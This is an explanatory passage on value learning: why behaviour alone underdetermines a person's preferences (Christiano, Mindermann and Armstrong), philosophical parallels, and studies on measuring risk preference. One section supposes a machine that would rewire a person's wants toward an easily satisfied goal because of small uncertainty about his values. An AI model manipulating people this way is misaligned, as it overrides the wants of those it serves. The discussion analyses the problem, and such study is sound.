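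Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this the basis of an argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" version of the problem, we know what a person would do in every possible situation, can compute anything, and need only a reasonable approximation of what she wants. He argued that we still wouldn't know how to find one. A machine meant to do better than she does must identify which of her actions are mistakes. But the usual way to improve a model is to make its predictions more accurate, and the most accurate model would reproduce her mistakes without having to label them as mistakes.

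Shah's experiment illustrates the argument on a small scale. The network that learned from scratch made the best predictions, but planning for the rewards it inferred earned almost nothing. Psychologists have identified many human mistakes, and identifying more would help with modelling, but they also rely on something besides prediction when they call an action a mistake. They may compare the action with the person's stated goal, the rules of probability or what she says after thinking it over, and in each case they assume that the standard is more trustworthy than the action.

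Christiano's argument is about inferring what people want, and it isn't evidence that they lack wants. In Shah's experiment, every simulated person had exact rewards, and the network still failed to recover them. The argument does limit what better data and faster computers can achieve. They should help when a model fits a real person badly for lack of data or computing power. But if nobody can say which of her choices were mistakes, even a complete record of her behaviour wouldn't solve the problem.

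## Check whether different parameter sets fit equally well

Even a complete record of what a person does, or would do, doesn't tell us which actions were mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) shows that if an observer assumes nothing about how rational the person is, the person's behaviour is compatible with every possible set of preferences.

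### Any wants can fit any behaviour

In their model, a person has two parts. A reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. A planner p turns the reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if

p(R) = π.

The observer already knows π perfectly, so he can't learn anything by watching longer. A situation may include everything that has happened to the person so far, so π can describe someone who learns or changes her mind.

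The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. A second part of the theorem is that if a planner can produce π at all, some reward function makes it do so.

Bob, a long-term smoker from the literature on value learning, takes every cigarette anyone offers him. At least three accounts of him fit.

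| What Bob wants | Reward for smoking | Reward for refusing | Planner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Follows a routine and ignores rewards | Smokes |
| To smoke | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Smokes |
| Not to smoke | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Smokes |

The same method works for Bob's whole life. If we assign a reward of 1 to whatever he does in each situation and 0 to everything else, a planner that picks the highest reward will reproduce all his behavior, including on the evening he locked himself out. If we reverse both the rewards and the planner, they predict the same behavior but imply that Bob hates everything he does. Mindermann and Armstrong call these pairs of planner and reward degenerate.

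A friend might instead say that Bob wants to quit and plans sensibly most of the time, but gives in when he sees a cigarette. Her account also fits what Bob does, but no better than the other three.

In Mindermann and Armstrong's model, a reward can depend on anything in the situation, such as the day of the week or whether an offer came by phone, so a perfectly rational planner fits every possible record of behaviour. Shoppers who fail the ranking test could still be rational planners, because the test assumes that they care only about the goods they buy.

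Most methods for inferring what people want avoid the problem by fixing the planner in advance, usually as someone who picks the best option except when making random errors. This greatly narrows the possible rewards, but it makes the choice of planner a normative assumption, a term Mindermann and Armstrong introduced.

### How costly a wrong account can be

Suppose a machine acts on Bob's behalf without knowing which account is right. Its regret is the value it could have achieved under his real reward function minus the value it did achieve. Mindermann and Armstrong borrow a bound that Everitt and other researchers proved in 2017. For any policy π that the machine follows,

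max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

In words, some reward function gives the machine at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

To see where the half comes from, suppose the machine decides each day whether to give Bob a cigarette, and scores 1 if it does what he wants and −1 if it doesn't. If it gives him one every day and he wants to quit, it averages −1 when it could have averaged 1, so its regret is 2, the worst possible. If it alternates, it averages 0 whatever he wants, so its regret is 1, half the worst. No policy can guarantee a lower regret, because its average if Bob wants to smoke is the negative of its average if he wants to quit, so one of the two is zero or less.

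The bound guarantees only half the maximum regret, and only in the worst case, although Mindermann and Armstrong describe the potential regret as "near-maximal" in their introduction. It treats every reward function as possible, including the one on which Bob hates everything he does. A machine that assigns a 99% probability to Bob wanting to quit can expect to do well by acting on that, but it can't get that probability from his behaviour alone.

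### Why simpler explanations do not settle it

Countless theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest, a preference known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this preference doesn't pick out a sensible account of what a person wants. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

Suppose the shortest program for everything Bob does is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit Bob must together produce that behaviour, so the pair can't be much shorter than a million bits. The degenerate pairs are barely longer than that, because each is just the program for Bob's behaviour plus a brief instruction, such as "ignore the rewards". They are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit him.

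We can also turn the friend's account into another of nearly the same length by reversing all its rewards and having the planner treat every reward as its opposite. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, so we can't reliably use simplicity to decide whether Bob wants to be healthy but has a weakness for cigarettes, or wants to be ill but, apart from smoking, is very bad at making himself ill.

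Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the friend's account is much longer than the degenerate ones. It has to specify the size of every bias. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include such differences as they occur in that particular person. Judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures and between individuals, and sometimes a person's judgment changes after hearing an argument. Choosing an account therefore adds information that isn't in the behaviour. Finally, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

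These arguments are weaker than the proof about the degenerate pairs, and Mindermann and Armstrong call their conclusion a conjecture. The friend's account is certainly long, but it may not be longer than the shortest program for what Bob does. If his brain works by wanting things and pursuing them with certain biases, a description of that process might be the shortest program, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would contain it plus an extra instruction. The long search also proves little, since physicists haven't finished their own search and still rely on simplicity. But these objections don't rule out the twin, because it is about as simple as the friend's account even if no account is simpler than hers.

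Appendices to the longer version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because ignoring rewards takes no time, and a small change makes the other degenerate pairs run quickly too. Limiting only the complexity of the rewards favours the account in which Bob wants nothing, while limiting only the complexity of the planner favours the accounts in which he always takes the highest or the lowest reward. Requiring the planner and the rewards to be about equally complex would exclude all three accounts, but it would allow mixtures, such as one in which Bob follows a routine on some days and wants whatever he does on the rest.

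All these lengths depend on the programming language. The result would be false in a language designed so that the friend's account is the single symbol 0 and every other account is enormously long. Switching between two languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but for some pairs of languages that amount is enormous, and it has no upper limit. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore restrict their claim to reasonable languages, in which operations such as "take the highest" and "reverse the sign" are short. They acknowledge that "reasonable" has no settled definition.

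People seem to think in something like the specially designed language. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong suggests that humans understand one another with evolved machinery, by treating another person as someone like themselves. The friend's account is short for anyone who already has that machinery and long for a computer that doesn't. If we added the machinery to the computer's language, simplicity would favor the friend's account, but only because the language would then contain the normative assumptions.

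### Predicting Bob correctly and misreading him

A theory can predict a person's choices in many different circumstances without identifying what she values, although researchers often hope that such predictions are enough. For example, Bob would go on smoking even if a treatment that always worked became available. The theory that he values smoking predicts this, as well as what he does when cigarette prices rise or he moves to a new town. But he may keep smoking because he is in denial about the damage to his health, or because he is convinced that he would start again whatever he did. In either case, most people would object to an assistant that offered him cigarettes at random moments, even though it predicted all his choices.

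The rival theory, that Bob doesn't value smoking but is addicted to it, predicts the same choices. People decide between the two theories using their experience of addiction, which is hard to write down as a rule. Testing the theories on more hypothetical situations doesn't help if both predict the same choice in every one.

Someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to get a result on day 100 presents an easier problem than Bob. The theory that she enjoys the task predicts her behavior correctly 99% of the time, and a theory with the correct goal but a few small errors could easily be less accurate. A single new observation would help, because she would take a shortcut to the result if she had one, whereas no shortcut would show which theory of Bob is right.

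We could consistently say that Bob prefers smoking and is wrong about his own preferences when he says he wants to stop, but we would be deciding to trust his actions over his words. A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by Armstrong, shows how much depends on such decisions. One machine might conclude that a coffee drinker doesn't really want coffee and drinks it because of some limitation, such as being unable to wake up without it. Another might conclude that people really want heroin, since those who try it go on to act as if they want it, and that people who have never tried it are making a mistake. Both machines could predict everyone's behaviour perfectly and disagree only about which behaviour is a mistake.

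### Three ways to read the theorem

Better questions or more varied situations can't resolve this ambiguity, because the observer in the theorem already knows everything the person would do. It is less clear what the ambiguity implies about whether people have true values. Mindermann and Armstrong write that an observer can't distinguish "the true decomposition" from others, which presupposes that there is one. So does regret, since it measures how far the machine falls short of a real reward function.

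If we take them at their word, they show that behaviour fails to reveal a fact that exists. One of their appendices supports this with a game of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house, so her opponent can beat her only if he holds the last two tens. He has been playing very confidently, and she stays in the hand. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. If we could read the program she runs, we might find that it estimates her chances from the cards and stays in when they are good, or that it estimates them from his manner and stays in when they are bad. Both programs produce the same move, but they serve different goals.

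Armstrong agrees in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that Alice's behaviour in other situations would normally show whether she wants love or money. For example, we could watch how she responds when her opponent flirts with her. But he adds that this works only because we assume she is a normal human. The theorem also allows an Alice who wants love but acts in every situation exactly like someone who wants money. Looking inside her might still reveal which she wants if we know what the parts of her program represent, but that is hard to work out for a brain.

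In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong goes further and writes that an agent having certain preferences "is not a fact about the world" but an interpretation that we choose for some purpose. The interpretation feels like a fact because humans instinctively interpret one another in much the same way.

Veedrac, the commenter whose remark had prompted the essay, answered with an analogy to temperature. We can measure heat on a scale that rises as things get hotter or on one that falls, and neither is the true scale. A machine that maximised the number on the second scale would freeze us. Yet some things are objectively hotter than others, whichever scale we use. Veedrac thought it just as objective that he likes some things more than others, because liking is a state he is in.

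The analogy works well for the twin accounts. Describing Bob as seeking health, or as seeking illness and treating every reward as its opposite, may just be describing the same man on two scales. The second description does harm only if someone gives its rewards to a machine with an ordinary planner. The analogy is less useful for deciding whether Bob wants to smoke. People who call him an addict and people who call him a contented smoker agree about what he wants in the rest of his life, so they aren't using opposite scales. Armstrong replied to Veedrac that an outside observer would have no objective reason to credit us with any particular preferences, and that it is enough for us to have them by our own methods of interpretation.

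That reply points to a third position, which Armstrong defends in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. He says the assumptions people use to interpret one another are part of the definition of human values. In his view, human values don't exist in the world on their own, so a machine can't just learn them, but it can learn what values humans attribute to each other. Since people mostly agree about when someone is angry or too drunk to think straight, he considers the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

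A commenter objected that this only moves the problem, because we also have to infer people's methods of interpretation, and the theorem applies to those as much as to wants. Armstrong conceded that extracting the methods is no easier but didn't think it impossible. He proposed looking for mental models in which a person labels some outcomes as better than others, and assuming that these labels correspond to what the person wants. The commenter found this more promising but pointed out that it still requires choices. When he imagines what Armstrong wants, Armstrong's labels are in his head, so we need a way to distinguish them from his own.

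The theorem is compatible with all three positions, because it concerns only what follows from behaviour. It does refute the popular view that a person's values are nothing more than what her choices reveal, because her choices reveal nothing without a premise about how she chooses. Mindermann and Armstrong also compare their result to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because whether Bob wants to smoke is a different question from whether he ought to, and the first question may have a factual answer that his behaviour doesn't supply.

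### Quine and Chomsky on translation

Philosophers had a similar argument about language in the 1960s. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since all three are present whenever a rabbit is. He could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one. But then he has to translate the word he takes to mean "same", and he can fit a different meaning of "gavagai" to the speaker's answers by changing his translation of that word too. Similarly, a change in the assumed planner can compensate for a change in the assumed reward, so that both pairs fit the same behavior.

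Quine concluded that two translation manuals could both fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still contradict each other, with no fact to make one of them right. He called this the indeterminacy of translation. Noam Chomsky objected that every science has the same problem. Theories go beyond their evidence, so rivals that fit the same evidence always exist. Physicists don't infer from this that there are no facts about physics, and he saw no more reason for linguists to infer that there are no facts about meaning.

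Quine replied in 1969 that he meant something stronger. Suppose we accept physics as it stands, although the evidence doesn't prove it, and know "the whole truth about nature", observable or not. That would settle the choice between a theory with electrons and some rival, but not the choice between the translation manuals, because both are compatible with every physical fact.

This gives the full-information test a clear form, but it doesn't show that translation fails it. Chomsky held that speakers have definite mental structures. If he is right, the physical facts include facts about those structures, which may favour one manual. Steiner's later critic made much the same reply about wants when Steiner appealed to the theorem about behaviour. To support Quine's conclusion, someone would have to show that rival accounts of Bob also fit everything in his brain. Quine offered mostly examples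 and general argument. Mindermann and Armstrong have a proof, but it covers only behaviour.

### Principles for interpreting people

The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, both influenced by Quine, asked what an interpreter must assume to make any progress. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson proposed a principle of charity. We have to interpret people so that most of their beliefs are consistent and true by our own standards, because otherwise we have no reason to think they have beliefs at all. Charity rules out the Bob who hates everything he does, because we would have no grounds for attributing wants to a creature that always acted against them.

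Lewis published an essay with the same title in 1974. He imagined that we know all the physical facts about a man named Karl and have to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. One of his principles is that we should credit Karl with beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does. Another is that Karl should believe, and perhaps want, what someone with his history ought to. These principles agree for most people most of the time. They conflict for Bob, because the first supports crediting him with a desire to smoke and the second may support crediting him with a desire to stay healthy.

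Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy might remain when no account of a person's beliefs and desires satisfies every principle. But he refused to believe that two quite different accounts could both satisfy all of them perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, it would only prove that we hadn't yet found all the principles. This is more a statement of faith than an argument, but it shows how someone could accept the theorem in full and still believe in true values, by treating each new tie as a sign that a principle is missing.

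Lewis also thought that such principles are part of our ordinary concept of a person, and so help to fix what "belief" and "desire" mean. That makes Armstrong's third position a smaller concession than it looks, because a definition can depend on us even if what fits it doesn't. People decided what counts as a mountain, but it is still a fact that Everest is one. If the assumptions people share are precise enough to classify Bob, there is a fact about whether he wants to smoke. Otherwise, there may be no fact about what Bob wants, even though there are plenty about what everyone else wants.

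Daniel Dennett was more willing to accept that two interpretations can fit equally well. In his intentional stance, we predict something's behavior by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that beliefs and desires are real in the way that a pattern in noisy data is real, because someone who sees the pattern can predict or describe the data more efficiently than by listing every detail. Two observers may see different patterns in the same data and dismiss different parts of it as noise, yet both could make money betting on what comes next. Dennett thought that if they were describing a person, there might be no deeper fact about which of them had found her real beliefs.

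This is close to Steiner's view that several models of a person can be acceptable at once, and it lets us say that people really have wants without saying that one list of them is correct. But Dennett judges a theory by how well it predicts, and the two theories about Bob predict equally well. Armstrong points out that the intentional stance is used to predict what Bob will do, whereas serving him requires knowing what would satisfy him. A stance that is excellent for prediction may be no use to a machine that serves Bob.

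### Human values as a placeholder

The phrase "human values" can hide much of this disagreement. *Don't use the phrase "human values"*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the phrase leaves unclear whether it means what people prefer or what is morally good, which people it refers to, and whether they have had time to reflect. It recommends that writers specify which they mean.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, defended the vagueness of the phrase "human values" in November 2025 in *The Ambiguity of “Human Values” Is a Feature, Not a Bug*. He argues that newcomers to AI alignment like to debate which values a machine should have, and a vague term lets them fill in whatever they like and move on. He thinks the harder problem is to understand how minds work and how to point one at any goal at all. He also uses the phrase as a placeholder for something in people that isn't the same as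 their preferences, morals, goals or emotions. He can't yet define it but expects to later.

Scientists often need such labels. Biologists spoke of genes for decades before they knew what genes were made of. But the label was no evidence that it referred to a single thing, and Wentworth doesn't claim that his label is. He wrote earlier in the same month, in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, that we don't know what human values are "or even whether they're A Thing at all". He did suggest looking for them by imagining something and noticing how much we yearn for it.

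That suggestion is also a normative assumption, and Bob is a hard case for it. A craving for a cigarette is a kind of yearning. In the discussion of his post, Wentworth said that drugs such as heroin can overwrite a person's values, and that people typically want to avoid this beforehand but have no particular reason to undo it afterwards. On that view, Bob may well value smoking by now. Conversely, a commenter said he considers helping sick friends one of his values, but the thought of driving over with their groceries mostly annoys him. Wentworth's test would leave that value out, while a test based on what people endorse would include it and might leave out Bob's smoking.

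### When a tie matters

Some differences between parameter sets that fit equally well don't matter. Davidson observed that if the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how much someone values three options, then −17, −2 and 13 do so equally well. The middle option is halfway between the others on both scales, so someone who maximises the average score is indifferent between getting it for certain and a coin toss between the other two. Mindermann and Armstrong treat such changes of scale as unproblematic, which is right unless someone combines scores from different people or, as with Steiner's ten models, from different accounts of one person.

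*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour either theory, and an engineer could use either to launch a satellite. But two accounts of a person may predict the same behaviour and still lead a machine to do very different things, because the machine uses each account's rewards without its planner.

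Whether a tie is harmless therefore depends on what someone plans to do. Suppose an assistant learns that Bob's cigarettes come from a contaminated batch. It should warn him whether he values smoking or wants to quit, so the tie makes no difference. Now suppose the assistant could hide his cigarettes. It should do so if he wants to quit but not if he values smoking, so it can't decide without favoring one account.

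Averaging the accounts can make things worse, because even a small doubt about which account is right can be enough to make a machine manipulate someone. In another appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong consider a machine that can change what a person pursues. Suppose Bob's life scores 60 out of 100 by his present wants. The machine could make him long for a blinking light, which is very easy to provide. His life would then score 59.8 by his present wants and 100 by the new ones. If the machine gives a 1% chance to the account on which the new want is truly his, the expected score after the change is about 60.2, so the machine makes the change. Since the machine chooses the new want, it will choose one that is easy to satisfy.

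When two accounts of a person's values fit equally well but recommend different actions, the person lacks a true value on that point only if nothing else rules out either account. Both must be consistent with all the physical facts about the person, including facts about the brain, and with the assumptions people share about what counts as a mistake. If this is true of two accounts of Bob's smoking, he has no true value on the point where they differ. He may still have definite wants on many other points. Every sensible account of him agrees that he doesn't want lung cancer, and an account that denied it would be wrong whether or not a single correct account exists.

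Researchers can look for harmful ties by fitting the same record with several plausible planners, such as one that discounts the future too steeply or one that gives in to cravings. They then check which option scores highest under each set of fitted rewards for the decision at hand. If it is the same option every time, the choice of planner doesn't matter for that decision.

The check can miss ties, because it covers only the planners someone thought to try. A program built around one planner will often return a single best set of rewards, and the user may never learn that a different planner would have fitted the data equally well. The check can also find ties that more data, or a different kind of data, would break.

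## Check whether the parameters carry over to other measurements

We can also measure the same person in a different way. If the Saturday worker has a single number r for her dislike of risk, we should get roughly the same r from her choice of jobs, a set of laboratory gambles and a questionnaire. Each of these is an elicitation method, a procedure for getting a person to show a preference. Attitude to risk is a good test case because researchers have measured it in dozens of ways, sometimes in the same people.

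### How well measures of risk agree

*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) reports how 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin scored on 39 measures of risk-taking in day-long sessions. Twenty-two were self-reports, such as how willing people are to take risks in general or when driving. Eight recorded how often people did risky things, such as smoking or gambling. The other nine came from behavioural tasks, most of which paid real money. In one task, each pump of a simulated balloon earns points, but the player loses that balloon's points if it bursts. A subgroup of 109 repeated the measures six months later.

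These are the average correlations, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

| | With self-reports | With frequency measures | With tasks | Same measure six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| Frequency measures | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

People's ranks hardly matched even from one task to another. When Frey and colleagues ranked everyone on each task and averaged each person's ranks, the averages looked almost the same as if the ranks had been random.

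They also fitted a statistical model that gives each person one general score for risk-taking and separate scores for narrower areas such as health and finance. The general score accounted for much of the variation in many self-reports and frequency measures, but for little or none in the tasks. General scores taken six months apart had a correlation of 0.85. So people do have something stable that resembles an attitude to risk, but the tasks don't measure it.

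Frey and colleagues cite research on impulsivity against the objection that the general score measures only a stable self-image. In that research, people's descriptions of themselves correlate at about 0.5 with other people's descriptions of them, while behavioural tasks correlate with those descriptions at only about 0.1. Frey and colleagues concede that their participants all completed the measures in the same order, which may have raised the correlations between neighbouring ones.

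Several members of the team and two other researchers looked more closely at six money tasks that the same 1,507 people had done. Every participant was risk-averse in the balloon task, meaning more cautious than someone who maximises average winnings, but 79% were risk-seeking in a card game. Only 13% were risk-averse in all six tasks or risk-seeking in all six, compared with the 9% expected if the results were shuffled at random.

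Fitting a model did not make the results from different tasks agree. In prospect theory, one parameter represents how much a loss counts relative to an equal gain. Its median was 1.64 in one set of gambles, 1.36 in another and 0.43 in the card game, so the typical participant seemed to care more about losses than gains in the gambles, but less than half as much about losses as gains in the card game. Participants' rankings also differed between tasks, since correlations between the parameters from different tasks were at most 0.12.

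### Stability over time

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 33 long-running surveys, covering 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents. Its model separates random error in a measure from real change in the person. Reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that isn't random error, averaged 0.61 for self-reports, 0.60 for frequency measures and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. About three quarters of the differences in scores on a typical behavioural task were therefore random error.

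Reliability varied widely around these averages. It was 0.91 for questions about smoking and 0.18 for questions about how often people did ethically risky things. Correlations between earlier and later answers fell as the surveys got further apart, and those for self-reports were highest in middle age. Correlations for the tasks showed no clear pattern with age and fell less over time, perhaps because the tasks captured so little signal to begin with.

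This kind of stability only means that people keep the same order relative to one another. If everyone became more cautious at the same rate, the correlation between old and new scores would be perfect even though every r had risen.

Agreement between different measures was low here too, with an average correlation of 0.17. The average was 0.41 between self-reports, 0.21 between frequency measures and 0.20 between tasks, but about 0.1 or less between measures of different types.

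### How random error hides agreement

Noise weakens a measure's correlations with everything else, an effect called attenuation. Suppose each score is a person's true level plus a random error unrelated to anything else. The errors widen the spread of scores on both measures but don't make the two rise and fall together. It follows that

observed correlation = true correlation × √(first reliability × second reliability).

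If two tasks have a true correlation of 0.8 and each has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.4. If each has a reliability of 0.25, the observed correlation is 0.2, the average that Bagaïni and colleagues found between tasks. A researcher who looked only at the observed correlation would probably conclude that people's attitudes to risk differ between the tasks, although in this example they are nearly the same.

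To undo the attenuation, the researcher divides the observed correlation by the square root in the formula, which requires knowing the reliabilities. One way to estimate them is to measure everything twice. If a person answers two versions of the same question, the random errors in the two answers should be unrelated, so whatever the answers have in common reflects the person rather than the errors. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv developed techniques for handling such errors in *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (2019) and applied them to repeated paid surveys of Caltech students.

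Suppose two versions of a gambling task correlate at 0.5, as do two versions of an investment task, and the two tasks correlate with each other at 0.4. Dividing 0.4 by 0.5 corrects for measurement error and gives the true correlation, 0.8. Gillen and colleagues replicated three classic experiments and found that correcting for measurement error changed the results substantially.

They also warn that measurement error makes statistical controls imperfect. Suppose a single risk parameter determines how much people invest, and a researcher has two noisy measures of that parameter. Each measure will help her predict investment even after she adjusts for the other, because each contains information that the other lost to noise. She may wrongly conclude that the two measures reflect different parameters.

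### Which disagreements survive

Frey and colleagues corrected each of their correlations for attenuation, using scores from six months later to estimate reliability. The correlations rose, but the gap between the tasks and the other two kinds of measure remained. Applying the same formula to the averages from both papers is rougher, but it shows how much the result depends on which measures we compare.

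| Comparison | Frey and colleagues, before | After | Bagaïni and colleagues, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports with each other | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Tasks with each other | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Self-reports with tasks | 0.06 | 0.11 | about 0.1 | about 0.26 |

In both data sets, self-reports and tasks still disagree after the correction. It is much less clear whether tasks agree with each other. The tasks in the long-running surveys were mostly about investment, gambling and insurance, while those in Basel and Berlin also included balloons and a driving test, which may partly explain the difference between 0.80 and 0.17. But the 0.80 is very uncertain. The reliability used to calculate it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.34, so the corrected correlation could be anywhere from 0.59 to above 1, the maximum for a correlation. If people did two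 tasks on the same day, a passing mood could also have affected both, making the corrected figure too high.

Frey and colleagues were wary of their own correction for a similar reason. Dividing by a very low reliability produced some enormous correlations, and they cite advice to correct only when both reliabilities are at least 0.7. The average behavioural task has a reliability well below that.

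Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that noise is the main cause of the disagreement. Some pairs of measures agreed better than others, and differences in reliability explained less than 1% of that variation. Whether the two measures were of the same type explained 7.5%, and whether they covered the same area of life explained 11.2%. But this analysis only compares pairs with one another. If all the tasks are about equally noisy, noise lowers all their correlations by about the same proportion, so it could lower them a lot and still explain almost none of the differences between them.

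Random error is a poor explanation for the difference between the balloon task and the card game. It should mostly average out over 1,507 people, yet everyone looked cautious in one task and most people looked reckless in the other. Correcting the correlations for random error wouldn't help, because a correlation ignores such differences in level. If everyone's r in one task were twice their r in another, the correlation would be 1, but an employer who used the r from one task for the other would have the wrong value for everybody.

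The correction also does not remove errors that repeat. If someone misreads a task the same way both times, she gets the same score twice, which makes the task look more reliable.

### Risk aversion without risk

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) suggests that errors of this kind are common. In the main version of its experiment, 184 people put dollar values on sets of 100 boxes. A set could be a lottery, which paid its owner the contents of one box chosen at random, or a "mirror", which paid the average of all 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contained $25 and the other 10 were empty, so the mirror paid exactly $22.50. A mirror involves no risk, so any value other than its exact payment is a mistake.

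As usual with lotteries, the participants valued likely gains below their average payment and unlikely gains above it, and did the reverse for losses. Economists generally attribute this pattern to the way people weight probabilities, and it is one of the main reasons for prospect theory. But the pattern was about 97% as strong when the participants valued the mirrors.

Aversion to losses also appeared with mirrors. Suppose half the boxes contain a loss of $10 and half a gain of $14. Someone who refuses the lottery may dislike the risk of losing $10, but the mirror carries no such risk because it pays $2 for certain. Participants turned down mirrors of this kind as well, and the effect was about 80% as strong as in lotteries.

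People who showed these patterns strongly in lotteries also tended to show them strongly in mirrors (a correlation of 0.62), whichever they did first. Only 14% showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concludes that the patterns are largely mistakes people make because lotteries are hard to value, and that they reveal little about anyone's taste for risk. In another version of the experiment, people named a price instead of choosing from a list, which changed their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

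The Saturday worker's employer could run a similar check. He could offer her a job that pays the average of 100 envelopes, 50 containing $200 and 50 empty. This job always pays $100, so she should prefer it to the sure job at $80. If she often takes the $80 instead, the r he fitted to her other choices may partly reflect how hard she finds such offers to work out.

### Were the participants confused?

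Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* and blamed a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one error on questions that checked whether they understood the instructions. According to the critics, these participants produced the match between lotteries and mirrors, and their answers were extremely noisy. They valued a plainly worse option above a better one (for example, a 10% chance of $25 above a 25% chance of $25) 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. Without them, the pattern in the median answers for mirrors seems to disappear.

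Oprea (2025) answered in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the pattern still appears in the mean for the remaining quarter, and that the median summarises these data poorly.

Both sides can be right about the numbers. Suppose half of a group value every mirror correctly and the other half pick a random amount between $0 and $25.

| Boxes containing $25 | Correct value | Median answer | Mean answer |
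|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| 90 of 100 | $22.50 | $22.50 | $17.50 |

The random answers average $12.50, so they pull the mean up for the small payment and down for the large one. The means then show the familiar pattern for gains, even though nobody in the group systematically misjudges them. If the same people also answer at random in lotteries, the patterns in lotteries and mirrors will be correlated. One objection, in a Data Colada post about the criticism, is that Oprea doesn't discuss how complexity would lead to the same predictions as prospect theory. Random answers within fixed limits are one possible mechanism, though a less interesting one than a shared rule of thumb.

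Whether Oprea's conclusion follows depends on why some participants were confused. If they answered at random because the sums were too hard, their lottery answers are unreliable too, and any risk parameters fitted to them are partly noise. That would support much of what Oprea says about measurement. If they thought a mirror was another lottery, their answers may show their real attitude to risk, applied to the wrong question, and Oprea's conclusion doesn't follow. Three quarters of the participants said they used the same or mostly similar strategies for mirrors and lotteries, which fits either explanation. Oprea found similar results among university students who had more training and higher stakes, so carelessness among online participants probably doesn't fully explain the result.

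### When disagreement counts against a shared parameter

Low agreement between two methods is evidence against a shared parameter only if researchers have removed measurement error and shown that the methods measure the same thing. Comparisons of self-reports with tasks meet the first condition fairly well but not the second. Questionnaires cover driving, health and work, while most tasks involve small sums of money. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that frequency measures also depend on opportunity, since someone without a car can't drive recklessly. A person might have one definite attitude to losing money and a different one to getting hurt. No single r would then describe her, but she could still have true values, with a separate parameter for each kind of risk.

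The disagreement among the six money tasks is harder to explain away, because adjusting for measurement error, skill with numbers and learning in the balloon task made little difference to it. These results are evidence against the idea that you can measure a person's r in one task and use it in another. They are weaker evidence that people have no attitude to risk, because the tasks differ in so many ways. Frey and colleagues suggest that people may work out what they prefer in response to how a task presents the options.

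To show that two tasks measure the same thing, researchers could add a riskless version of each and check that people understand how it differs from the original. A high correlation alone isn't enough. Responses to Oprea's lotteries and mirrors were much more strongly correlated than responses to any two of the six money tasks, whose highest correlation was 0.34, even though the mirrors involved no risk.

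## Check whether people discover or construct their preferences

When two methods of measuring a woman's attitude to risk give different results, each may be distorting an attitude she already has. Or she may have had no definite attitude until someone asked, and each method helped her form one. Economists and psychologists have argued about this since the 1970s.

### What each hypothesis predicts

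Plott (1996), in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, called the first explanation the discovered preference hypothesis. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, summarises it as the claim that everyone has coherent preferences, which biases can hide when a task is unfamiliar. According to the hypothesis, people with enough practice and enough at stake make considered choices that reflect those preferences. The psychologist Paul Slovic defended the constructed preference view, which holds that people often construct a preference only when they need one, and that the elicitation method affects the result. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe these views as opposite poles and say most researchers believe in a middle ground, where people construct preferences when they are new to a kind of choice.

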